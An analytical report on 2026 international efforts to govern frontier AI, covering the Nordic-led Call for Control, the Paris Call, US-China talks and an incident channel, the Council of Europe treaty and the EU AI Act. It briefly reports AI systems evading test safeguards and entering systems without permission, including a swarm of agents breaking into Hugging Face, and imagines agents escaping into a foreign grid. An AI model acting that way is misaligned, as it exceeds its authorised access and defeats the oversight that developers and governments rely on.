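In September 2026 a group of mostly small and medium-sized countries asked for more than any summit had. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland started the appeal and recruited other leaders directly. Støre said Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada answered his text within ten minutes, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney had his own proposal for a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

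The leaders pointed to AI systems that had got around test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The text, which stands in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
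- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The last request covers much of what a working accord would need: a rule, a way to check compliance and a procedure for when a model becomes dangerous. It includes no penalty, and the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" the institution.

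When the call appeared on 21 September, 22 leaders had signed it, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Few of the signatory countries have a leading AI developer, so most of the leaders were asking for limits on other countries' companies.

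Støre blamed American reluctance on the race with China. Zeff and colleagues reported him as saying that he heard the American president say only beating China mattered. Experts in Norway were unimpressed by Støre's appeal. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* ("Harsh criticism of Støre's AI appeal"), for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, quoted Professor Morten Goodwin as saying it had no real power. The appeal had no legal force, but it put mandatory testing and an international institution on the agenda two days before the UN Security Council met on AI.

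### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. Governments and companies jointly signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

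Official lists of the signatories differ, partly because the call stayed open to new ones. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also named ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The Dutch government's list the next day, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI.

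By then, the French presidency's own list had reached twelve states, ten companies and seven civil society groups, according to Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026). It included Kenya but not Japan or the United Kingdom. The count of twelve states is probably the best one because France hosted the meeting, but it is unclear from the two governments' lists whether Japan and the United Kingdom signed.

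The missing companies matter as much as the missing states. Google, Meta and xAI made the Seoul commitments but did not sign in Paris. No Chinese company appears on the Canadian or Dutch list, although Zhipu AI had signed at Seoul.

### What the Paris Call commits them to

The signatories' three main commitments are to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone in the AI business accountable according to their role, and to share information about incidents. Qualifiers weaken each commitment to a different degree.

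The common evaluation framework is to build on existing ones, with shared technical standards and tools. It will concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish their findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, but they will publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and the results of dangerous-capability tests are often sensitive. They gave the safety institutes' network a role in making results comparable, but did not say who will run the repository or when it will open.

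**Accountability.** Developers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that their national authorities have set or recognised. The promise adds little where the law is already strict, and requires little where the government relies on voluntary schemes, as the American government largely does. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

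The promise on outside testing is looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives outside testers little access could plausibly claim that it already complies. As Technomedia pointed out, companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already accepted the principle of external evaluation at Seoul. It is still unsettled whether an independent expert can examine a model before its release.

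The firmest promise is that developers will install fail-safe mechanisms to shut down their models. It applies during training and internal use, when outsiders know least about a model, as well as after release. It covers only operations within the developer's control. That excludes copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which several signatories publish. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards from these copies, but they promise no particular remedy.

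A shutdown mechanism also needs a rule for when to use it, and the lack of shared risk limits matters most here. Two companies could see the same warning sign in training, and one could stop while the other continued, without either violating its commitments.

**Incident alerts.** The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but they agreed only to "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. No government or company promised to report a particular kind of incident within a set time. Governments did commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also want to align how they classify incidents, and the OECD could help with this because it already has agreed definitions and a common reporting framework.

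The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas in which participants saw an urgent need for results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. The difference has little practical effect, since none of the three main commitments gives signatories a way to check on one another.

CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported, and the text supports this criticism. It has no deadlines, no common risk limits and no consequence for a signatory that does nothing. Macron was more favourable, saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and greater responsibility for developers. His view has some merit, because rival companies accepted a duty to be able to stop their own training runs,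 which the Seoul commitments had not spelled out. But it does not answer CeSIA's complaint that the promises lack force.

The Paris declaration asks for much less than the Call for Control, which its signatories cite as groundwork. The Call, issued seven weeks earlier by most of the same governments, asked for mandatory testing and an institution that would bring states together when a model crossed a threshold. The Paris declaration makes testing conditional and drops the institution and the thresholds. The governments gained the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States and China signed neither document.

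The next attempt may come through the G20, to which the United States, the EU and China all belong. According to The Next Web, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

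## The talks and understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China have also discussed AI safety without the other governments that attend the summits. By early December 2026 they had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. None of these commitments is legally binding, and neither government appears to have published rules for the channel.

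| Date | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials exchanged views but issued no joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue but did not set one up |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Officials held an AI dialogue within their trade talks |
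| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | The two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | No new mechanism, but the American side reported an understanding on military AI |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Six months later, officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry in Geneva. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and named the United Nations as the main channel for global governance.

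The two delegations disagreed about what belonged on the agenda. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their export controls, because they wanted to talk about the risks of the technology. The Chinese side considered the controls part of the subject. The two governments did not publicly hold a second round before Biden left office.

The presidents made more progress in Lima that November. Both governments reported that the two men had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. This was the first such statement by China's leader with an American president, and it remains the clearest commitment on AI that the two countries share.

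The commitment was easy for both sides to make, since neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. It covers only the final decision, so AI could still analyse warnings of an incoming missile, rank targets and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little else to go on. Neither side can check the other's compliance, because the software in nuclear command systems is among the most closely guarded in either country.

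### No pact in Beijing

Some websites report that Trump and Xi signed an AI pact in Beijing in May 2026, but the official American record does not support this. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit is detailed enough to include the number of beef plants whose export listings China renewed, yet it does not mention AI. An administration that advertised "historic deals" is very unlikely to have left out a signed agreement with China on such a contested technology.

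In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported for Singapore's Straits Times that the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue in May but did not formalise it. That account is consistent with the two governments' announcement in September that they were establishing a dialogue.

### Two texts from one summit

The September agreement grew out of trade talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal. Within a week, both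 governments had announced a channel.

China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had handled the Geneva talks. One advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that senior officials already meet there regularly. It also makes it easier for either side to trade a safety measure against a tariff or a chip licence, and the officials taking part are not the ones who would handle a runaway model.

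Each government published its own list of results after the Washington summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the American passage on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave the Chinese one.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
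| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement, and "AI" throughout |

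The sentences match so closely that negotiators probably settled the wording together. The main difference is the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Most researchers reserve that term for systems far beyond human ability, which would make an "SI incident" much rarer than an "AI incident". The two governments presumably mean the same thing for now, but a later administration that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could exploit the difference.

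The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries are to conclude "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found the Chinese statement light on details. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

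Officials in the two capitals then described the deal differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The American government therefore treats the dialogue as a substitute for common rules, while the Chinese government is more willing to treat it as a step towards them.

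### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

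These positions are closer than they sound. Trump refused global rules, while Xi asked for coordination between the two countries, which Trump had already accepted in September. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump also told the American broadcaster NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what the minimum would be. Neither country therefore has anything to carry out yet.

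Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human.

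Those statements differ greatly in scope. A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule covering only major operations could let a general order an attack and leave thousands of individual targets to software. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the presidents chose in Lima, because an officer who approves a machine's list without time to read it is still involved. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more of warfare than the Lima statement but impose a weaker obligation.

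Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account. Xi's call for human control is compatible with it, but the Xinhua report does not mention military decisions, and EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since China had accepted a similar idea in Lima, but outsiders cannot tell what China thinks it agreed to until Beijing gives its own version.

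It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The Korea Times had expected the "next exchange" to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Trump and Xi did talk about AI there. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of officials. If the presidents' conversation was the only exchange, the detailed work on the incident channel has probably not begun.

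Trump and Xi also met President Putin that day, and the three issued a joint declaration. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the other two, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI, although the declaration would have been a natural place to bring Russia into the Lima commitment.

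### What would make an incident channel work

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese engineers would see an attack from American servers. They would not be able to tell whether a laboratory had lost control of its software or an intelligence agency had begun an operation. If Washington quickly explained what had happened and which servers to block, Beijing would have less reason to strike back. The danger is plausible, since a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

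Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires the two sides only to recognise that they share a vulnerability, not to trust each other first. Sun said it would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergencies. The September texts supply none of these. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

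Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up that line in June 1963, because urgent messages between their leaders had taken many hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. The line used a pair of teleprinters instead of telephones, so each leader could read a careful translation and think before replying.

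The Soviet and American governments did not agree on what they had to report until 1971, when each promised in a separate agreement to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. An AI channel needs such a threshold from the beginning, because AI accidents are far more common than nuclear ones. Bessent's phrase, a threat to national security, leaves each government to judge for itself what qualifies. A more useful test might be whether an AI system has entered another country's critical infrastructure, or whether its developer has lost the ability to stop it. The OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards cover everything from a biased hiring tool to a power cut, so the channel would need a much higher cut-off.

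A hotline also helps only if somebody answers it. Lim and Kok recall that in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two presidents had had a direct telephone link for about a year, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until a week after the bombing. In April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, American diplomats again struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Two years earlier, Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, had complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

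These failures had political causes and were not the fault of the equipment. China's Defence Ministry said in 2023 that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Chinese leaders have often withheld contact when they objected to the other side's behaviour, while American officials think contact matters most in a crisis. Chinese officials may also be unwilling to speak before the party leadership has settled its position. A channel between technical staff could avoid part of this problem if both governments authorised the staff in advance to exchange basic facts without waiting for a political decision.

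Neither side will use a channel that exposes its secrets. On the 1963 hotline, each country supplied the coding tapes for the messages it sent, so neither had to reveal its best encryption. But a useful warning about a runaway AI system would describe how to recognise the system and what it is attacking, and the message itself could reveal a weakness in software that both countries use. The governments could agree on a short standard notice that gives the time, the networks affected and the steps under way, but omits the model's design and the details of the flaw. The country receiving the notice would still have no proof that an attack was an accident.

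Company engineers will usually know about an escape before any official does, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the plan. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would be too slow for an attack that spreads in minutes. Each government would need to require its own laboratories to call within perhaps an hour, and to have an office that could take the call at night.

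Regular practice would help keep the line usable. American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages every hour, often passages of literature, to catch faults before a crisis. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help a damaged American ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their purpose. An AI channel should be used to prevent similar misunderstandings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit group, argue for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). A yearly exercise with an invented incident would be cheap and would reveal any failure to answer while it was still harmless.

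### Why each side distrusts the other

American officials say that China is stealing the American lead in AI. On 8 September 2026, three government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a method known as distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. Some of the strongest supporters of caution also fear a Chinese lead. In a September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that such a lead would be a grave danger to the world.

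Chinese officials call the charge of theft groundless and say the United States is using security as an excuse to hold China back. Asked on 12 November about a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, the spokesperson Mao Ning said Washington should stop inventing "Chinese spy" stories as a pretext for restrictions, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026). The United States tightened its chip restrictions four days later, three days before the presidents met. Wang Yi had said in September that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Beijing sees American AI policy as seeking roughly that kind of advantage.

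China also objects to the United States making AI agreements with select groups of countries. On 16 November, a reporter asked Mao about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The Chinese outlet Jiemian (2026) reported her reply that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

Both sets of complaints have some basis, and they make a broad accord unlikely for now. American officials who think China copies every advance will not want to explain how American safety tests work, and Chinese officials who think safety is a pretext will suspect any limit that would lock in the two countries' current positions. The incident channel is easier because neither side has to slow down. Harjani made a related point, saying that little would change in the competition itself.

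### Europe outside the room

The EU takes no part in the dialogue or the channel, and this would hurt it most in an emergency. If a Chinese or American model attacked networks in several countries at once, Washington and Beijing might be exchanging facts while European governments were still trying to find out what had happened. The EU can require reports from companies that sell models in Europe, but these would not cover a Chinese laboratory's internal system, which may never go on sale there. The United States and China could also agree on what counts as a serious incident, and others would then find it hard to establish a different definition.

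Staying out of the talks lets the EU keep its own AI rules without defending them in a bargain over tariffs and chips, and the EU still benefits from any drop in the risk of a US-China crisis. It would have little authority to make promises about military AI anyway. France, the only EU country with nuclear weapons, joined the United States and Britain in 2022 in committing to keep humans in control of decisions to use them.

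The loss is probably larger, but the EU could reduce it without joining the talks. It could ask Washington to pass on any warning that affects European networks, and offer Beijing a similar channel for warnings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the EU could raise both ideas. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported, but sharing incident warnings would not require common rules.

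## The Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

The EU is not part of the talks between the United States and China, but it has two legal instruments, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act. The convention is the first binding treaty on AI, but only the EU has ratified it, it is not yet in force, and it leaves out most of what an accord on dangerous models would cover. The AI Act sets safety duties for any company that sells a powerful model in Europe, including American and Chinese companies.

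### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. The convention creates no new human rights, and governments may rely on existing laws, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The drafters took their definition of AI from the OECD.

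Article 16 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) comes closest to a safety rule. Governments must have measures to identify, document and reduce the risks of AI systems, and these measures must require testing before first use "where appropriate". Governments must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights. The article sets no threshold for dangerous models, so each government decides when testing is appropriate.

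The exclusions further weaken the treaty as a safety accord. National defence is outside it. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities are still expected to comply with international law. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticised the national security exclusion as a blanket exemption. The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy. A laboratory's unreleased model would therefore usually fall outside the treaty. Parties must exchange useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

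### The bargain over companies and national security

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each government must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would rely mainly on the AI Act.

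This compromise came from a dispute between the United States and the EU, which *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs from interviews about the negotiations. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. The Biden administration said it could accept binding rules only for the public sector, because Congress had passed no law that would let it regulate private AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

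The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that states such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security agencies, but the European Commission had no mandate from the member states to agree. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, points out that mostly like-minded governments led these talks and still needed an opt-out for companies. An accord with China would have to bridge much wider differences.

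The treaty requires every party to take some measure against risks from private companies, so Hoxtell overstates the exemption by describing companies as outside the treaty unless a government opts in. The difference may be small in practice, since no outside body can overrule a government that chooses a weak measure.

### How compliance works, and who has joined

Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference will decide the format of the reports, so the first countries to ratify will have a large say in how much the reports reveal. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties, and a party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

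*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot be in force before February 2027. Some websites wrongly say it has been in force since November 2025.

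The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden. Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. Even before the text was final, the Global Governance Institute found it hard to imagine the Senate approving any major new human rights treaty, in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*. Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 also covered the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law (Federal Register, 2026). The EU gave up default coverage of companies in exchange for an American signature that will probably not lead to a legal commitment soon.

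China took no part in the negotiations, which the Council of Europe opened to non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation. Eleven of these states took part, including Mexico, Israel and the United States. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship, and China would probably read this as criticism of its practices.

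Once the treaty is in force, other states can ask to join, but the Council's Committee of Ministers must invite them, and every existing party must first agree (Council of Europe, 2025). Any single party could therefore keep China out, but the United States could do so only if it ratified the treaty.

### What the EU AI Act asks of the most powerful models

The AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ commonly used elsewhere, and the hundred thousand chips in the earlier example would reach it in about 28 hours. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model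 does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models that used less compute.

Developers of these models have four main duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its computers against attack and theft.

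A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed steps. Signatories must examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Very different governments worry about much the same dangers. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the law.

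The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

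The EU's simplification package of 2026, known as the digital omnibus, didn't change these duties, which are the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk, or their start date. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Those for areas such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The package also gave the AI Office more control over applications that a company builds on its own model, and banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

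### Can Europe's market spread the rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through trade, without other governments having to sign anything. A company that already has to meet European rules often finds it cheaper to apply them worldwide than to follow two standards.

Part of this argument fits frontier models well. A company usually trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests the model for biological weapons knowledge to meet EU rules, the results also apply to the model it sells in the United States. Filters and other safeguards around the model are easier to vary by country. There is some evidence that American companies take the duties seriously, since OpenAI notified the EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It is harder to know how much the law changed what companies do, because several developers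 had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and the code drew on that practice.

The law applies to Chinese developers too. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt it if it poses systemic risk. But no Chinese company was among the code's original signatories. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or assets in Europe, and it could not recall copies that users had already downloaded.

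### Where the rules overlap

Governments can reduce duplicate work through mutual recognition, in which each accepts tests or reports produced under the other's rules without changing its own law. Mutual recognition requires both sets of rules to cover roughly the same models and dangers.

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶, with most duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Large developers' models above 10²⁶ | Public services that could influence opinion, with no compute threshold |
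| Before release | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risk | Published safety framework and a report on the model | Much the same as California | Security assessment and registration with the regulator |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days in the code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 1 to 4 hours for serious network incidents, under cybersecurity rules |
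| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

The rules in the EU, California and New York overlap enough for the three to start by aligning incident reports. Developers could use a single form if they filed it by the shortest of the three deadlines and sent a copy to each authority. Requirements for safety frameworks could also be aligned, because all three ask large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks. Recognizing each other's test results would be harder. California requires a developer to describe its assessments but does not set a standard for them, so the Commission would have little reason to accept a California report in place of an evaluation.

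California's law allows state officials to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and legislators could extend this to EU rules. American states cannot make treaties, but they can coordinate with foreign governments. California has linked its carbon market with Quebec's since 2014, and a federal court upheld the arrangement in 2020.

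China's rules overlap less than they appear to in the table. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the assessment before release concerns what a chatbot says. Under the accompanying standard, a service must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, many of which are political, so European officials could not treat a pass as evidence that a model is safe. A Chinese safety framework of September 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. Cooperation with China could more realistically start with labels for AI-generated content, which both Chinese and EU law now require, followed by common methods for testing models on cyberattacks and weapons.

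### What market access cannot reach

Companies can keep a product out of Europe. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American launch, and in 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that process images as well as text. Apple blamed EU competition law and Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, so neither case is direct evidence about the AI Act's obligations for AI models, but both show that a company can treat Europe as a separate market when it dislikes the rules. Staying out for long means losing sales, though, and both companies later brought AI products to Europe.

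Political resistance is a bigger threat to the rules. The American government has threatened tariffs over EU digital regulation, and the EU showed with the omnibus that it will postpone parts of the AI Act under pressure from business. Washington also opposes the state laws that overlap most with Europe's, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If California's and New York's laws were overturned, the EU would have no binding American rules on frontier safety to recognise.

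The largest gap is models that companies keep for internal use. The AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use can count as a market release if it is essential to a product sold in Europe or affects people's rights there. But a laboratory in California or Hangzhou that used its strongest model only to design the next one would probably fall outside that test, even though a model can escape or be stolen before anyone sells it. China's generative AI measures also exclude systems that companies do not offer to the public. California goes further than both by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

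## The United Nations process and China's proposed world AI organization

The United Nations is the one forum where the United States, China and all the EU countries sit with nearly every other government. In 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can make rules. China is also building its own AI organisation, which 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to establish. The United States opposes UN control of AI and has no part in the Chinese project.

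### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, an expert group advising the Secretary-General proposed both UN bodies: a scientific panel, similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and regular talks that would use the panel's findings to work towards a common framework, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Governments promised both that month, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 without a vote. Its resolution covers only non-military AI.

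American support did not last. In September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed all multilateral governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

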